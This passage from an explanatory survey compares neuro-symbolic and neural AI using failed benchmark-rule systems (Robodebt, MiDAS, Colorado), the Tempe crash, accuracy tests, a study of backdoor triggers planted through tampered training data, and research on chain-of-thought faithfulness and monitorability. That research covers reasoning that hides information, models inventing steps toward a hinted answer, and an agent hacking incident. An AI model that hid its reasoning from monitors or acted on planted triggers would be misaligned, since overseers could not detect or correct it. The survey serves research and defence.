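This makes Tempe the closest of the four cases to neuro-symbolic AI, although the car's logic was a set of assumptions about movement and had no formal guarantee. The three government systems had no concept extractor, so they can't show how a network and rules fail together. But a neuro-symbolic benefits system would need the same kind of rules from the same kind of sources, and its rule layer could inherit every fault in them. People know about these four systems because they failed, so the cases don't show how often such faults occur. They also don't show that a neural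 network would have done better.

### Did readable rules make the faults easier to find?

Defenders of rule-following systems can accept all this and reply that when a rule is readable, people can at least find the mistake.

| System | Main fault | Who drew attention to it | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado | Wrongly encoded rules | Reporters, auditors and claimants' lawyers | Nearly two years after press reports, for the cancer rule |
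| MiDAS | Averaging, and fraud findings without evidence of intent | Politicians and federal officials, among others | 22 months of automatic decisions |
| Robodebt | Unlawful averaging | Government lawyers, then recipients and tribunals | About five years after the first legal warning |
| Tempe | A missing case | Crash investigators | Until after the death |

The best evidence in defence of symbolic rules comes from Colorado. In 2005 the consulting firm Deloitte identified 175 defects in the system's Medicaid rules. Reviewers could find a fault by comparing an entry in a decision table with the law. But finding a fault did not ensure that anyone would fix it. Newspapers reported the problem with cancer patients in May 2005, and the state did not correct the rule until March 2007.

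The people affected by a decision had a harder time than the reviewers. Citron describes a 60-year-old woman who has lost her apartment, spent two weeks at her sister's house and now lives on the street. She is homeless under federal law, which could entitle her to more food stamps, but the program doesn't classify her that way. The caseworker might have entered the facts wrongly, or the program might contain a wrong rule. The woman can't find out which, because the designers chose not to have the system record the facts and rules behind each decision. Citron calls the system a "black box". It had no equivalent of MYCIN's WHY and HOW, even though it consisted entirely of rules.

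Caseworkers reviewed Colorado's decisions before issuing them, but people checking a computer's answer tend to trust it and stop looking for evidence against it, which is called automation bias. Michigan's figures are consistent with this, since the agency reversed 44% of the fraud findings that had involved an investigator. The figures don't measure how much the investigators helped, because the cases the computer passed to them may have differed from the rest.

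The Robodebt rule was so simple that lawyers could object to it before the scheme began. In 2014 they advised the social services department that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The next year's Cabinet proposal mentioned neither the averaging nor the legal problem. In 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, concluded that the scheme complied with the law. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that one official had intentionally misled colleagues preparing the Cabinet proposal, and that another had intentionally misled the Ombudsman.

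Tribunals also ruled against averaging many times, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*, but the scheme continued. It ended only after the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior lawyers, advised in September 2019 that parts of the averaging process broke the law. The rule had always been easy to understand, but the people who understood it either could not stop the scheme or did not try.

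Readable rules did make the error easier to repair. Once the government accepted that averaging was unlawful, it could cancel every debt based on averaging without deciding whether each person had under-reported. If a neural network had produced the debts, a court might have had no single step to reject, and officials might have had to review the cases one at a time. Michigan had to do that even with readable rules, because the rules could not establish who had meant to cheat.

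In Tempe, the programmed logic let investigators reconstruct the software's predictions almost moment by moment. Uber's engineers then added crossing away from a crosswalk to the goals the software could assign to pedestrians, and had it keep an object's earlier positions when it reclassified the object. In a simulation of the crash, a September 2018 version started braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the collision.

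Nobody had made those changes earlier, though Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times. Operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers, and Uber had used motorised dummies to train them for it. The company therefore knew about the hazard, and its engineers could have read the list of goals. But noticing a missing rule is harder than checking a written one against the law, because the reader has to think of the case that the missing rule should have covered.

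The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that agencies make the business rules and algorithms behind automated decisions available to independent experts for scrutiny, give people a clear way to have decisions reviewed, and explain the process in plain language. It also recommended that the government consider giving a public body the power to audit such systems. With these measures, people outside the agency who have no reason to defend the rules could read them.

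### When no rule fits

Even correct rules cover only the situations their writers had in mind. The car from earlier sections must stop for a red light or a pedestrian. Suppose the lights are stuck on red and a police officer in the road is waving cars through. The car will stop for both the light and the officer, and wait indefinitely. Engineers can add an exception for police officers, but the concept extractor then has to recognise an officer and distinguish a wave from a signal to halt. Someone also has to decide what the car should do if a child steps into the road while the officer is waving.

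When a system's rules give no answer, it still has to do something, so its designers must choose a default, which is itself a rule. Uber's software treated unknown objects as stationary, and MiDAS treated a failure to respond as fraud. A shield that allows everything its rules don't forbid will let through dangers nobody listed, while one that blocks everything its rules don't permit may leave a car stopped in a tunnel.

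Designers can also leave a gap in the rules for a person to fill. Florida limited how long families could receive cash assistance, but allowed more time in cases of "hardship". The computer program did not define the word. A caseworker interviewed the applicant by telephone, decided whether the circumstances amounted to hardship under the state's rules, and entered the answer for the program to use.

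Such arrangements need staff, but governments often buy these programs to save on staff. Citron worries that agencies will abandon policies that require discretion because they are hard to automate. In Massachusetts, technology specialists dissuaded officials from adopting benefits policies that would have been difficult and expensive to program, so the limits of the software wrongly shaped the law.

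Lawyers distinguish between rules and standards. "Drive no faster than 30 miles an hour" is a rule, and "drive at a speed that is safe for the conditions" is a standard. Anyone with a speedometer can check whether a driver followed the rule, but 30 may be far too fast in fog. The standard covers fog, ice and conditions nobody foresaw, but the driver has to judge what is safe, and a court may have to judge whether the driver was right.

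### Explained reasons and firm limits

Two leading developers of language models have recently moved towards standards. In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution, which it uses to train its general-access Claude models. According to the announcement, *Claude's new constitution*, the constitution replaces a list of standalone principles with explanations of why Claude should act in certain ways, but keeps firm rules for some especially high-stakes cases. When aims conflict, it generally gives top priority to not undermining appropriate human oversight, because Anthropic thinks current models may be mistaken or have flawed values.

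In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* sets out five values that now structure the guidance, including honesty and respect for human agency, and retires much of the detailed advice on style. Models must still stay within firm boundaries that OpenAI sets. The company argues that more capable models need judgment when instructions don't cover a situation, and it is exploring ways to teach them why the principles matter.

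Both documents are guidance in ordinary language, not symbolic rules, and no rule layer derives a model's answers from them. Even the firm limits depend on a model to interpret and apply them, so they lack the guarantee a rule layer provides. But the documents do address a weakness of rule layers, which can only apply the conditions they contain. A model that has learned why a rule exists may act sensibly in a case the rule's writers never considered.

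The counter-argument is that judgment is harder to audit. Citron could count Colorado's wrong rules because the state had corrected them one by one, and each correction could be compared with a law. Nobody could similarly count the mistakes of a model that has to balance honesty against care, since two reviewers may disagree about whether it struck the right balance. Mistakes of judgment are also harder to correct. When Colorado removed the income limit for cancer patients, the change applied to all of them at once. A model that misjudges one request may handle a very similar one well, so engineers can't be sure retraining has fixed the problem without testing many more cases.

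Someone who favours judgment over rules can answer that Robodebt ran for four years even though it was about as easy to audit as a program can be. A caseworker with discretion might have looked at a student's payslips and dropped the matter. But caseworkers also make mistakes, and theirs would have been scattered through thousands of files, with no single formula that the Solicitor-General could declare unlawful.

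The choice can therefore differ from one decision to another. A firm limit makes most sense where a mistake would be serious and the forbidden act is easy to describe. A program can sometimes enforce such a limit independently of the model, for example by blocking connections to outside computers. A precise rule is a poor substitute for judgment where the right answer depends on a person's circumstances or intentions. Michigan's agency still had to judge whether people had meant to cheat, but it did so only after the program had accused them.

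## Head-to-head tests of accuracy, unfamiliar inputs and tampered training data

Researchers have to run a rule-following system and a neural network on the same cases to find out which makes fewer mistakes. A fair comparison is difficult because the two systems often differ in age, size and training data as well as in whether they follow rules. The most informative experiments give both systems the same network for reading the input and change only what happens afterwards.

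### Accuracy on familiar tasks

Corallo, Conti and colleagues (2026) compared DeepProbLog with a neural network in *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?*. Both systems had the same visual encoder, the part of a network that turns an image into numbers, and trained on the same images. DeepProbLog used the encoder to detect concepts and then applied written rules to them, while the neural network's final layer learned to produce the answer directly.

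DeepProbLog and the neural network were almost equally accurate. When adding a handwritten digit to a given number, DeepProbLog got 98.8% right and the neural network got 98.4%. On multiplication, the scores were 98.8% and 98.5%, respectively. They were 93.2% and 92.7% on matching clothes, and 84.8% and 85.2% on choosing driving actions from street scenes. DeepProbLog's rules were complete and correct, but the neural network had enough examples to do nearly as well without them.

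Broader comparisons show larger differences but are less fair. The survey by Delvecchio and colleagues of research from 2017 to 2024 compares seven hybrid systems with purely neural ones. The table gives each hybrid's lead in points on the measure used for its task.

| Task | Hybrid's lead |
|---|---|
| Finding relations between things named in a document | +10.8 |
| Common sense about time, in dialogues | +6.5 |
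| Detecting fake news from text and images | −3.7 |
| Writing replies in goal-oriented dialogues | −9.4 |
| Common sense about time, in multiple-choice questions | −10.5 |
| Answering questions about 3D scenes | −10.5 |
| Checking claims against evidence | −20.0 |

The win in the dialogue test is hard to interpret because the two scores measure different things. The hybrid's score depends on whether its two top-ranked answers were both correct, while GPT-3.5's is standard accuracy. The other win makes more sense, because facts in a document often combine by rules. For example, if a company has its head office in Lyon, and Lyon is in France, then its head office is in France. But on other datasets for that task, the hybrid only matched its rival.

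The losses aren't clear evidence against rules either. The neural claim checker could learn from unlabelled text, whereas the hybrid relied on a small training set, and the neural fake-news detector used more advanced vision models. Delvecchio and colleagues conclude that hybrids excel when a task has explicit rules and needs structured reasoning, but often struggle in open domains, where neural models benefit from huge amounts of unstructured data.

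Rules can also make up for a shortage of training examples. In 2019 Mao and colleagues built a hybrid that answers questions about pictures of simple objects. With 10% of the training images, it did about as well as rivals that used all of them. But this advantage may shrink with more data. The survey describes a 2023 system by Pryor and colleagues that used rules to work out the structure of conversations. It did well when labelled examples were scarce, but a simpler network without the rules outperformed it when there were more.

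Hamilton, Nayak and colleagues (2022), in *Is Neuro-Symbolic AI Meeting its Promise in Natural Language Processing?*, examined 59 studies of neuro-symbolic language systems. They looked for five benefits that supporters had promised: reasoning, coping with unfamiliar data, interpretability, learning from less data, and transferring to new subjects. Their short answer was "we are not there yet". Only 15 studies reported that their systems coped with unfamiliar data, and 12 reported none of the five benefits.

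Systems that applied rules explicitly achieved 37.8% of the possible benefits, against 29.4% for systems that absorbed the rules into a network's internal numbers. This is weak evidence for explicit rules, because one of the five benefits is interpretability, which is easier to achieve when the rules are visible. Hamilton and colleagues also had to rely on what each study reported about itself, and they couldn't compare accuracy because nearly every study used its own dataset. The lack of common tests has persisted. *Neuro-Symbolic AI for Cybersecurity* (Hakim, Adil and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 103 publications on computer security and found that evaluation standards were still at an early stage.

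### Longer problems and new combinations

Someone who can add two-digit numbers can add twenty-digit numbers by the same procedure. A neural network trained only on short problems may fail on longer ones, where one might expect symbolic rules to help.

Dong, Mao and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Logic Machines*, built a network that imitates the operations of logic. They trained it on family trees of 20 people and tested it on trees of 100. Given only who was whose son, daughter, father or mother, it worked out other relations, such as who was whose uncle, without any mistakes. They compared it with a Memory Network, a purely neural design from 2015, which was 99.9% accurate at telling whether a person's father was in a tree of 20 people but only 59.8% accurate on trees of 100.

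The difference was even greater in a puzzle about restacking blocks. Both systems trained on puzzles with at most 12 blocks. The logic network then solved every puzzle with 50 blocks, while the Memory Network solved none, even with only 10 blocks. The logic network also always found a path between two points in a 50-point graph, while the Memory Network did so 12% of the time.

These systems were poorly matched. The logic network applied the same small calculation to every pair or group of objects, so its design already suited problems of any size. The Memory Network received the facts as a list and had to identify each object by an arbitrary number. Both started from symbols rather than images, so the experiment did not test perception. The logic network kept its learned rules in its weights, where nobody could read them, so its success supports building logical structure into a network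 but not making the rules readable.

*Deep Symbolic Learning* (2022) presents a system that learns both its symbols and its rules from images. In one test, the system had to determine whether a row of handwritten bits contained an odd number of 1s. After training on rows of four, it answered correctly for 98.7% of rows of 20. A single misread bit reverses the answer, so if its errors were independent, the system misread fewer than one image in a thousand. But as with two-bit XOR, a system that swapped 0 and 1 throughout would score just as well.

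Marra and colleagues describe a 2023 study by Liu and colleagues that trained a network and symbolic rules together. The system beat neural models at adding numbers longer than those in its training data, and at the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with extra disks. *Neurosymbolic Object-Centric Learning with Distant Supervision* (2025) reports a similar advantage at adding the digits in unfamiliar images. The comparison included two general vision-language models, but these had only 7 billion parameters and would be weak by current standards.

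Marra and colleagues suggest that such benefits depend on whether the rules still hold in the new setting. For example, the rules of addition hold for numbers of any length, but a traffic rule may not hold across a border.

### Planning against modern language models

Language models are a much stronger test for symbolic systems than the older networks. A classical planner takes a formal description of what each action requires and changes, then searches for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal. *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?* (2025) compared nine language models with the classical planner Fast Downward and found that even the best model did not plan reliably.

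Newer language models have largely caught up with symbolic planners. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025, since updated) found that the best models could write valid plans of more than 200 steps. The researchers also replaced the meaningful names in each problem with arbitrary ones, which didn't affect the planners because they don't use the meanings of names. GPT-4.1 solved 20 of the original problems but none of the renamed ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro did only modestly worse on the renamed problems, although it used much more reasoning text and sometimes reached its limit.

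However, renaming may not have made the problems unfamiliar to Gemini. In its reasoning text, it often identified the original puzzle, such as the box-pushing game Sokoban, from its structure. The results therefore don't show how well it would plan for a kind of problem it had never encountered.

Giving a model explicit rules can still help a great deal. In *Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents* (2026), a vision-language model identified the objects in a simulated home, and a planner used a formal model of the possible actions to decide what to do. Together they completed 94.5% to 99.5% of the tasks in one simulator and 90.3% to 97.8% in another, beating a freely reasoning model with 27 billion parameters by 35.5 and 73.4 percentage points. But the planner had an explicit account of each action's effects, which the neural model had to infer, and nobody has a complete account of that kind for a real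 kitchen.

Some of the best results come from using a neural network to choose among rules. *Neuro-Symbolic Meta-Policies for Temporal Knowledge-Graph Memory under Partial Observability* (2026) tested question-answering agents with limited memory. The best agent used a network to choose which written rule to apply at each step. Purely neural agents did far worse than agents with fixed written rules, but they also had a harder job, because they had to choose directly among 245 possible actions.

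The gain was smaller on a real robot arm. *NS-VLA* (2026) describes a system that breaks an instruction into steps, keeps track of the current step symbolically and passes it to a neural control network. In 100 attempts at picking up, moving and placing objects, the system succeeded 60% of the time, against 40% for a purely neural system, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. However, the researchers also refined the control network with an extra training method, so the symbolic part may not account for all of the gain.

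### Altered questions and noisy images

*Robustness of Neurosymbolic Reasoners on First-Order Logic Problems* (2025) makes a closer comparison by testing the same language models (7 to 32 billion parameters) with and without a theorem prover. When the researchers changed the content of the logic problems, accuracy moved by less than 5% with the prover and generally by more than 10% without it.

But the versions without the prover generally scored higher on both the original and the altered problems. In a made-up example, a system that drops from 60% to 57% is more stable than one that drops from 85% to 73%, but it makes more mistakes. A user who wants correct answers would choose the second system, at least for problems like these.

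Noise in images affects the network that supplies the symbols, so its effect depends heavily on that network. *The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models* (2025) compared two sources of symbols for a rule-based program, a network trained for the task and a large general-purpose model given prompts. Adding 3% random noise to the images did more damage to the specially trained systems. These seemed to have memorised quirks of their datasets, since they gave the "correct" labels even for objects too ambiguous to identify. Both approaches used rules, so the rules can't explain why one was more robust.

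Rules can still prevent some failures under new conditions. *Position* (2026), which argues for combining networks with symbolic solvers, reports that neural solvers can be nearly perfect on familiar data but break constraints on unfamiliar data, even with extra computing time. A symbolic solver would prevent those violations, but it would not stop answers that satisfy the constraints and are based on misread images.

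### Training data with a hidden trigger

Unlike random noise, a backdoor is deliberate sabotage. Someone tampers with a model's training data to plant a hidden behaviour in it. The model works normally until it receives an input with a particular signal, called the trigger, and then gives a wrong answer.

Corallo and colleagues used their matched systems to test whether rules protect against backdoors. They assumed a dishonest data supplier who could alter some training images and their final labels, but not the rules or the training software. In the main experiments, they tampered with 10% of the training examples and tried four known kinds of trigger. They trained each model five times and averaged the results.

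In a targeted attack, the trigger is meant to produce one chosen answer. The table shows how often it did so, as a range across trigger types. The arithmetic and clothing results omit one type because it failed against both systems in arithmetic and worked erratically on clothing.

| Task | Chosen answer | Neural network | DeepProbLog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0, 9 or 13 | 84–99.9% | 1–10% |
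| Multiplication | 0 | 93–99.9% | 91–99.9% |
| Multiplication | 1, 24 or 81 | 80–93% | 1–10% |
| Multiplication | 13 | 60–89% | 0% |
| Clothing | Bag or trousers | 97–99.9% | 80–82% |
| Clothing | Ankle boot or T-shirt | 98–99.9% | 55–59% |
| Driving | Forward, stop or no action | 51–99.6% | 47–99.3% |
| Driving | Forward and stop together | 42–99.7% | 0% |

DeepProbLog's addition results look excellent, and its true record may be slightly better than the table suggests. The paper's definition of a successful attack excludes cases where the attacker's chosen answer was already correct, but the published figures appear to include them. When the researchers tampered with only 0.5% of the data, both systems had attack success rates of about 10% when the target answer was 9, 6% when it was 13 and 1% when it was 0. These rates almost exactly match the shares of all sums that come to 9, 13 and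 0.

The driving results are much less reassuring. DeepProbLog never gave the contradictory answer "forward and stop", which its rules exclude. But a trigger could make it choose "forward" about as easily as it could make the neural network do so, and driving on when the car should stop is the more dangerous error. The rules also allowed "no action", although that answer never appeared in the original dataset.

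Untargeted attacks, which succeed if the trigger causes any wrong answer, mostly worked on both systems. On the driving task, they succeeded 43% to 96% of the time against DeepProbLog and 44% to 95% against the neural network. DeepProbLog did somewhat better on the clothing task, where attacks succeeded 74% to 78% of the time against it and at least 98% against the neural network. One kind of trigger worked better against DeepProbLog (86%) than against the neural network (56%).

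Multiplication was the exception, with DeepProbLog's rates ranging from 1% to 52%, compared with 80% to 91% for the neural network. Corallo and colleagues attribute this to the large number of possible answers, which makes it harder for DeepProbLog's network to learn wrong answers that fit the rules. The tampered labels changed each answer to the next one. When adding, misreading a 5 as a 6 also raises the answer by one, whatever the other number is. When multiplying by 4, the same misreading changes the answer from 20 to 24, so misreading a digit usually can't produce the tampered label.

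### Which wrong answers the rules allow

To explain why some targets were so much easier than others, Corallo and colleagues define a target's reachability. In the arithmetic tasks, the attacker controls the image of a digit but not the number that comes with it. Suppose that the trigger always makes the network read the same digit, z. For multiplication, the reachability of a target is then

max over z of the share of given numbers c for which z × c = target.

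When the target is 0, the attacker needs the network to read the digit as 0. Zero times any number is 0, so this works with all ten given numbers and reachability is 100%. The rule provides no protection for this target because the wrong answer still satisfies it.

The target 24 is possible with four of the given numbers, but each requires the network to read a different digit: 8 if the number is 3, 6 if it is 4, 4 if it is 6, and 3 if it is 8. A trigger that always produces the same reading can succeed with only one of the four numbers, so reachability is about 10%. The target 13 has a reachability of zero, because no two digits multiply to 13.

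The measured results follow this pattern closely. With the target 24, the trigger worked in 14% of cases when the given number was 3, 33% when it was 4, 37% when it was 6, 14% when it was 8, and never with any other number. These rates add up to about 98%, as one would expect if the trigger had a single reading in each training run and that reading varied from run to run.

The clothing task worked the same way. The system was given the name of one item and had to identify a garment in an image. The rules required the two to suit the same season and belong on different parts of the body, so a T-shirt was an acceptable answer with only some items. The trigger succeeded at least 99.7% of the time with those items and never with the others. A bag was a much easier target because it goes with everything except another bag.

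Reachability is a strict limit only if the trigger produces the same reading every time. It is also less informative for the driving task, because the attacker controls the image that every concept comes from. In that task, reachability is 100% if any combination of concepts leads to the chosen action, and zero otherwise. For "forward", a combination that looks like a clear road is enough.

DeepProbLog protected arithmetic better than a checker that inspects only finished answers could. Suppose engineers added such a checker to the neural network, and the attacker wanted the trigger to produce the answer 13 in the addition task. The checker could reject 13 when the given number was 3 or less, because adding a single digit could not bring the total to 13. It would have to allow 13 for the numbers 4 to 9, since some digit would make that answer correct, so the trigger could succeed with six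 numbers out of ten. In DeepProbLog, a wrong answer has to come from misreading the digit, and reading it as 8, for example, gives 13 only if the given number is 5.

The rules stopped the learned trigger from producing certain answers, but they did not remove it from the encoder. When Corallo and colleagues examined the encoder's internal numbers, they found that DeepProbLog had learned to group images with the trigger separately from other images. This grouping appeared when they had tampered with only 1% of the training data, a smaller share than in the neural network. If engineers reused the same encoder with different rules, the trigger might affect the answers.

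These experiments cover a small part of what a real attacker might do. Each task used a single image, and the attacker could falsify only the final labels. Someone who could also falsify concept labels might teach the network wrong concepts that lead to an answer the rules permit. Corallo and colleagues tested only DeepProbLog, so other rule layers might do better or worse. Digits and garments come in ten known kinds, but no one can list everything that might appear on a street.

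The results suggest one practical defence, which is to give the rules information that the attacker can't alter. Corallo and colleagues propose adding trusted context to tasks that now depend on a single image. Suppose traffic lights also broadcast their colour by radio, and the car's rules forbid "forward" whenever the broadcast is red. A trigger in the camera image could still make the car miss a pedestrian, but it could no longer make the car run a red light unless the attacker had also tampered with the broadcast.

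## What each kind of system can truthfully say about its reasons, and how people use it

DeepProbLog and the matched neural network were almost equally accurate, but only DeepProbLog could show how it derived each answer from rules. Such a derivation is worth having if it accurately describes what produced the output and if people make better decisions after reading it, but an explanation can meet one of these conditions without meeting the other.

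### What a rule trace reports

Suppose a pedestrian steps in front of the car that has learned to report pedestrians as red lights. The road has no traffic lights. The car stops and records this trace:

- red light: 0.97
- pedestrian: 0.01
- rule: if red light or pedestrian, stop
- action: stop

Every line of the trace accurately describes what the program did. The "red light" symbol had a value of 0.97, and the rule turned that value into a decision to stop. The trace also passes a causal test, because setting "red light" to zero would make the car drive on. It becomes false only when someone reads it as a description of the road. In Marra and colleagues' terms, the trace is faithful to the symbolic computation but does not explain how the network produced its symbols.

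MYCIN's traces didn't have this gap because they ended in facts that a physician had typed in, rather than in a number from a network, as the car's trace does. A colleague who doubted one of those facts could ask the physician about it.

Some neuro-symbolic systems can't provide even this much. A network trained with a semantic loss runs without the rules, so it has no derivation to show. When a system keeps its rule layer, Marra and colleagues think people can usually interpret the system if the reasoning isn't too complex and the network gives the symbols their intended meanings. A derivation with hundreds of steps may be too long for a doctor with ten minutes per patient to use, even if it is faithful.

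### Explaining a network after the fact

Since an ordinary network has no derivation either, researchers have built methods that explain its outputs from outside. One of the best known, LIME, fits a simple model to the network's behaviour around a single case. Suppose a network rejects a loan application. LIME makes many slightly altered copies of the application, runs the network on them, and looks for a simple formula that gives similar answers. If small changes in income often reverse the decision and small changes in age don't, the formula will give income a large weight.

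The formula describes the network's outputs for applications similar to that one, but not necessarily how the network produces them. It may give weight to income when the network relied on something correlated with income, much as ProPublica's formula matched COMPAS by including race. It may also fail to match the network for very different applicants.

In *Neuro-Symbolic methods for Trustworthy AI*, Michel-Delétie and Sarker doubt that after-the-fact explanations contribute much to trustworthiness, and warn that such explanations may even conceal faults. For example, a lender could present a respectable explanation for decisions that a biased network made for other reasons, which is known as fairwashing.

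Their warning applies to part of neuro-symbolic AI too. They sorted 34 neuro-symbolic papers by the kind of explanation each offered. In 24 of them, the explanation came from the way the system made its decision. In eight, the researchers used symbols to explain a model after the fact, and the remaining two were hard to classify. A rule such as "if income is below £20,000, refuse" looks the same whether the system applied it or another program inferred it afterwards, so only someone who knows how the system works can tell which happened.

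### Whether written-out reasoning drives the answer

Language models can generate explanations in plain English. Many produce a chain of thought, which is step-by-step reasoning written out before the answer. It may look like a MYCIN trace, but no rule layer derives the answer from it, so the answer may depend on factors that aren't in the text.

*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) describes three ways this text can mislead readers, each of which needs its own test.

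| What goes wrong | How researchers test for it |
|---|---|
| The model settles on an answer and then writes a justification | Plant a cue that changes the answer, and check whether the text mentions it |
| Writing the text helps the model compute, but the words don't describe the computation | Cut or alter the text, and check whether the answer gets worse |
| The text carries hidden information in its choice or order of words | Reword it without changing its meaning, and check whether the answer gets worse |

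Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, added cues to multiple-choice exam questions. When a cue influenced the answer, DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length, described that influence 59% of the time, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without this training.

A model may also omit some kinds of hints more often than others. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes a test by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 solved 445 logic puzzles. It acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time but helpful ones less than 2% of the time. Testing it only with harmful hints would have made its reasoning seem almost completely open.

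Critics can object that planted cues are artificial, so *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) used ordinary questions and looked for inconsistencies. For instance, a model might argue plausibly that one river is longer than another, then argue just as plausibly for the opposite when the question reverses the two names. Models that reason at length did better than others but still sometimes wrote unfaithful reasoning.

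Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, take a more favourable view. They argue that these tests look only for failures, and that a faithful explanation should also help people predict what the model will do in similar cases. They gave 18 models questions such as whether a patient has heart disease, and collected each model's answer and explanation. Other language models then predicted how it would answer a question that differed in one or two details, first without the explanation and then with it. The score is

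(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without).

For example, if the explanation raises prediction accuracy from 80% to 85%, it removes 5 of the 20 percentage points of error and scores 25%.

The 18 models scored between 11% and 37%. A model's own explanations also helped more than other models' explanations of the same answer, even when the other models were stronger. An explanation that was only a plausible story should not have had this advantage, so the result suggests that models have some information about themselves that an outsider lacks.

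Between 5% and 15% of the explanations, depending on the model, led all five predicting models to the wrong prediction. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue straight, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve.

A rule trace would do very well on part of this test. Anyone who has the car's rule can predict exactly what the car will do if "pedestrian" changes from no to yes. But if the camera image changes, for example to show a pedestrian in a heavy coat, they can't predict from the trace which symbols the network will produce.

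Newer models, whose written reasoning may be less informative, have replaced the leading ones in that study. Davies and Bearman report that in September 2026 OpenAI disclosed "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" in GPT-6 Astra. Monitorability is how well a reader of the reasoning can spot misbehaviour. The model could also do many more tasks without writing any reasoning, and it had much more control over what its reasoning contained. Google DeepMind called Gemini 4 Argon's reasoning legible but harder to monitor than that of past models. Anthropic still finds some unfaithful reasoning in its tests, though its more powerful models are improving.

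A model that can disguise its reasoning won't necessarily do so, and imperfect reasoning can still be useful. After a hacking incident involving its own agents and the company Hugging Face, OpenAI said its system for monitoring written reasoning would probably have caught the activity if it had been running. However, none of the three developers publishes results for all the kinds of test in the table. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that gains on one measure of faithfulness may not carry over to others, so training a model to do better on one kind of test may not solve the problem.

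### Tracing the computation itself

Researchers can examine the computation inside the network instead of relying on its written explanation. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes doing this with Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model added 36 and 59 without writing out any steps, the researchers found two parallel paths. One estimated the size of the answer, and the other computed its last digit. The paths then combined to give 95.

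When the researchers asked Claude how it had got 95, it described the school method of adding the 6 and the 9 and carrying the 1. That method gives the right answer, but Claude had not used it. Claude need not have been hiding anything. Anthropic suggests that it learned to explain arithmetic from text that people had written, but had to develop its own way of doing arithmetic during training.

Other explanations were faithful, though the text alone would not have shown which. When Claude worked out the square root of 0.64, the researchers found internal activity representing the square root of 64, an intermediate step in its written reasoning. For the cosine of a large number, they sometimes found no sign of the calculation that Claude's reasoning described. When they gave it a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards and invented steps that led there.

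The researchers could also test whether a step mattered by changing it. Claude completed a sentence about the capital of the state that contains Dallas by first representing "Texas" internally and then producing "Austin". When the researchers replaced the internal representation of Texas with that of California, Claude produced "Sacramento". The test gave them the kind of causal evidence about an ordinary neural network that a rule trace provides about a symbolic system.

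The interpretability company Goodfire found similar structure in Llama 3.1 8B, a small model with public weights. To find the month six months after August, the model turns August into 8, adds 6 to get 14, and turns 14 into February. It seems to use the same mechanism for several other tasks that resemble addition.

These findings refute the claim that neural networks are unreadable in principle, but not the more modest claim that nobody can produce a complete account of an arbitrary decision by a large model. Anthropic acknowledged in 2025 that its method captured only a fraction of the computation, even for short prompts, and that some of what it showed might come from the tools rather than the model. A person needed a few hours to understand the results for a prompt of tens of words. At that rate, a hospital could investigate a few suspicious decisions, but not the thousands it makes in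 a week.

Research in 2026 has extended these methods. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* lists several new studies that compare written reasoning with a model's internal features or with circuits, the groups of connected parts that carry out a particular computation. But an analysis can still find one pathway and miss another that does the same job, so an engineer can't rely on it to show that a car will never ignore a pedestrian.

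Better tools for interpreting neural networks would also help neuro-symbolic systems, because their concept extractors are neural networks. Marra and colleagues suggest tracing circuits in the neural part to explain where its symbols come from. In the car with the pedestrian shortcut, engineers might find that the "red light" output responds to legs and faces. The rule trace would then fully explain the last part of the decision, and the circuit would partly explain the rest.

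### Whether explanations help people catch mistakes

A faithful explanation might still fail to help its readers. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments that tested this with 3,800 people. Participants estimated New York apartment prices with help from a simple formula, which multiplied features such as the number of bathrooms by fixed weights and added up the results. Some people saw the formula and others saw only the prices it predicted. The formula used either two features or eight, but the researchers made both versions predict the same price for nearly every apartment, so any difference in people's behaviour came from how much they could see.

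The first experiment had 1,250 participants. Those who saw the two-feature formula were the best at guessing its predictions, so they understood it. But they followed those predictions no more closely than people who saw an eight-feature black box. Following the model more closely would have helped, because people with a model did better than those without one but worse than the model itself.

The formula priced an imaginary apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms far too high, because it added $350,000 for every bathroom. More surprisingly, people who could see the formula stayed closer to this price than people who couldn't, even though the cause of the error was on their screens. A repeat with 750 people and prices typical of the whole United States gave the same result.

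Two more experiments suggested why. When people estimated each price before seeing the model, those who saw the formula no longer did worse at correcting its mistakes. The same was true when a message pointed out that an apartment was unusual. In the final 2021 version of the paper, the researchers suggest that the details of the formula may have distracted people from the odd layout. People who had just worked out the model's prediction may also have had that high price in mind when making their own estimate.

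Pricing apartments for a small payment is very different from diagnosing patients. But the model was the kind Rudin recommends, a short sum that anyone could follow, and showing it to people made them worse at catching its biggest mistake.

Explanations in words can be even more misleading. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) describes an experiment in which participants made a choice, saw an AI system's suggestion with an explanation, and could then change their minds. Participants with no experience of AI who had first chosen correctly switched 73.3% of the time when a wrong suggestion came with a text explanation. Bar charts misled people with AI experience most often, 59.0% of the time. When people were wrong and the AI was right, they switched only about half the time.

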